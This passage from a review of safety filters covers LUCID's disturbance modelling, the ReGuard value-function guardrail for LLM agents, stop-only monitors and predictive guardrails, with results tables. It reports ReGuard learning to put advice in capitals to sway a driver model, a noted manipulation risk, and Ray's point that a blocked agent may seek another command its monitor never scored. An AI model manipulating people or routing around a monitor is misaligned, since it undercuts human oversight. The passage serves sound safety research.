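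Averaging missed a third of the unsafe states in the version with pushes, which confirms the problem on a system where the true answer is known. Without the second limit, false alarms rose to 38 per cent with reversed steering and 76 per cent with pushes.

LUCID also outperformed the averaging filter in a harder simulation, where an arm had to slide one block onto another while mass, friction and bounciness varied. Without a filter, one task policy failed in 54 per cent of runs. The averaging filter did not change that rate, but LUCID reduced it to 19 per cent and raised the success rate from 44 to 73 per cent.

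LUCID's gain in success was smaller in another test, in which Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical settings. LUCID cut failures from 47 to 11 per cent, but the success rate rose only from 33 to 34 per cent. More than half of the filtered runs neither failed nor finished the task.

On a real robot that served a fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, modelling the disturbance cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. The guarantee behind these results is weak, because conformal prediction covers only runs like the calibration runs, and the disturbance is designed to steer the imagined runs away from those. The training may also miss the worst disturbance, and no disturbance can produce an outcome the world model has not learned to represent.

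### A guardrail made from a language model

A *guardrail* checks the inputs or outputs of a language model while people are using it. Most guardrails classify text and block what looks harmful. Pandya and colleagues built a guardrail called ReGuard that learns a safety value function from the consequences of an agent's actions and replaces unsafe actions with better ones.

ReGuard is a further-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. A language model normally scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training turns these scores into values of Q. The margin changes only when the agent acts on a complete message, so the tokens before that keep the old margin.

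Training on safety alone tends to make a language model produce gibberish. To counter this, Pandya and colleagues let ReGuard choose only among tokens that are likely under the original model. They don't use the usual penalty for departing from the original model because it would shift the values, and zero would no longer separate the states from which failure can be avoided from those from which it can't.

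In the main test, the agent read a text description of a simulated road with two round obstacles, and chose at each step whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. It had to reach the far side without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. Each guardrail first drove by itself, without another agent to correct:

| Guardrail | Success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
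| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on ratings by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the guardrail with access to the true state, which suggests that a text description is enough to learn a useful value function for this task. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative because neither model was trained on the task, GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, and both are now more than a year old.

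ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its fallback policy. The monitor approved 99 per cent of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which the fallback failed (a true-negative rate of 0.56). Discounting is unlikely to be the cause, because in reach-avoid training it makes values too low. Pandya and colleagues found that the learned value was close to that of the guardrail with access to the true state, but that it overestimated ReGuard's own ability to recover. A better fallback policy might have recovered from some of the states in which ReGuard's failed. The main condition of the filter theorem is that the monitor correctly predicts whether the installed fallback will succeed, and ReGuard's monitor does not meet it.

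The shopping test described earlier was much smaller, with only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded from seven of them, GPT-4o matched it without any special training, and the original Llama model succeeded from five. A difference of two carts is too small to support much of a conclusion.

### Why the guardrail that only stops had the fewest failures

Pandya and colleagues then used each guardrail to protect three Llama models of increasing size as the models drove. One baseline guardrail followed the design of LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier. The researchers retrained it to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and its only response to a predicted crash was to stop.

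This guardrail had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, and a run stopped before a crash didn't count as a failure. A real car at speed doesn't have that option. The guardrail's success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models, because a stopped run never reaches the goal. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, although it had trained with only the smallest.

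Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only monitor hardly helped, even when that policy drove well on its own. The monitor had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, and by then it is usually too late to recover. If the braking car had such a monitor, was travelling at 20 metres per second and acted ten times a second, the warning would come about 2 metres before the wall, but the car needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor based on V warns at the last point from which the fallback can still succeed.

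In a third test, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. When it gave advice only if its value function indicated danger, failures fell from 55 to 25 per cent. With a driver that ignored advice unless it sounded urgent, they fell only from 68 to 57 per cent. ReGuard learned to put its recommended action in capitals for that driver. The experimenters had supplied the correct steering choice in the prompt, so the test measured ReGuard's ability to persuade, not to find a safe manoeuvre. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that systems trained to anticipate people's responses could also manipulate them.

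Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and name two main limits. Training needs a simulator that reliably detects failures, and few exist for the tasks people give to agents. The failure set is also fixed during training, so a new budget rule or a new user's needs would require a new value function. For robots, *AnySafe* (2025) partly addresses the second limit by training one value function for many possible failure sets, and the user then shows the robot an image of what to avoid.

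### Does more prediction make agents safer?

Other researchers build predictive guardrails without a value function, by asking a language model to describe what an action will lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach in November 2026. They did not test ReGuard. In one setting the agent saw the prediction as advice, and in another a predicted violation blocked the action and the agent had to propose a new one. The table compares blocking with no prediction at all, in simulated office workflows and household tasks:

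| Agent | Workflow safety score (0–100) | Workflow completion score (0–100) | Household tasks completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking improved safety for every agent in the workflows, but for only one of the four in the household tasks. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. Advice was less effective than blocking in the workflows, and it lowered the safety score of two agents.

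The predictions became less reliable at longer horizons, where a value function is supposed to help most. Some of the safety gain remained even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the content of the predictions, so a warning alone may make an agent more careful. These guardrails also lacked a trained fallback policy, so after a block, the agent that had proposed the unsafe action had to find a safe one.

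Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, also points out that an agent may change what it proposes after a guardrail blocks it, so error rates measured on recordings of unguarded agents may not carry over. For example, an agent that can't delete a file with one command may look for another that the monitor has never scored. This problem affects learned filters whose thresholds come from recorded runs, so Ray's experiments rerun the agents with the guardrail in place. A filter with an exact value function would avoid the problem because its guarantee covers every task policy.
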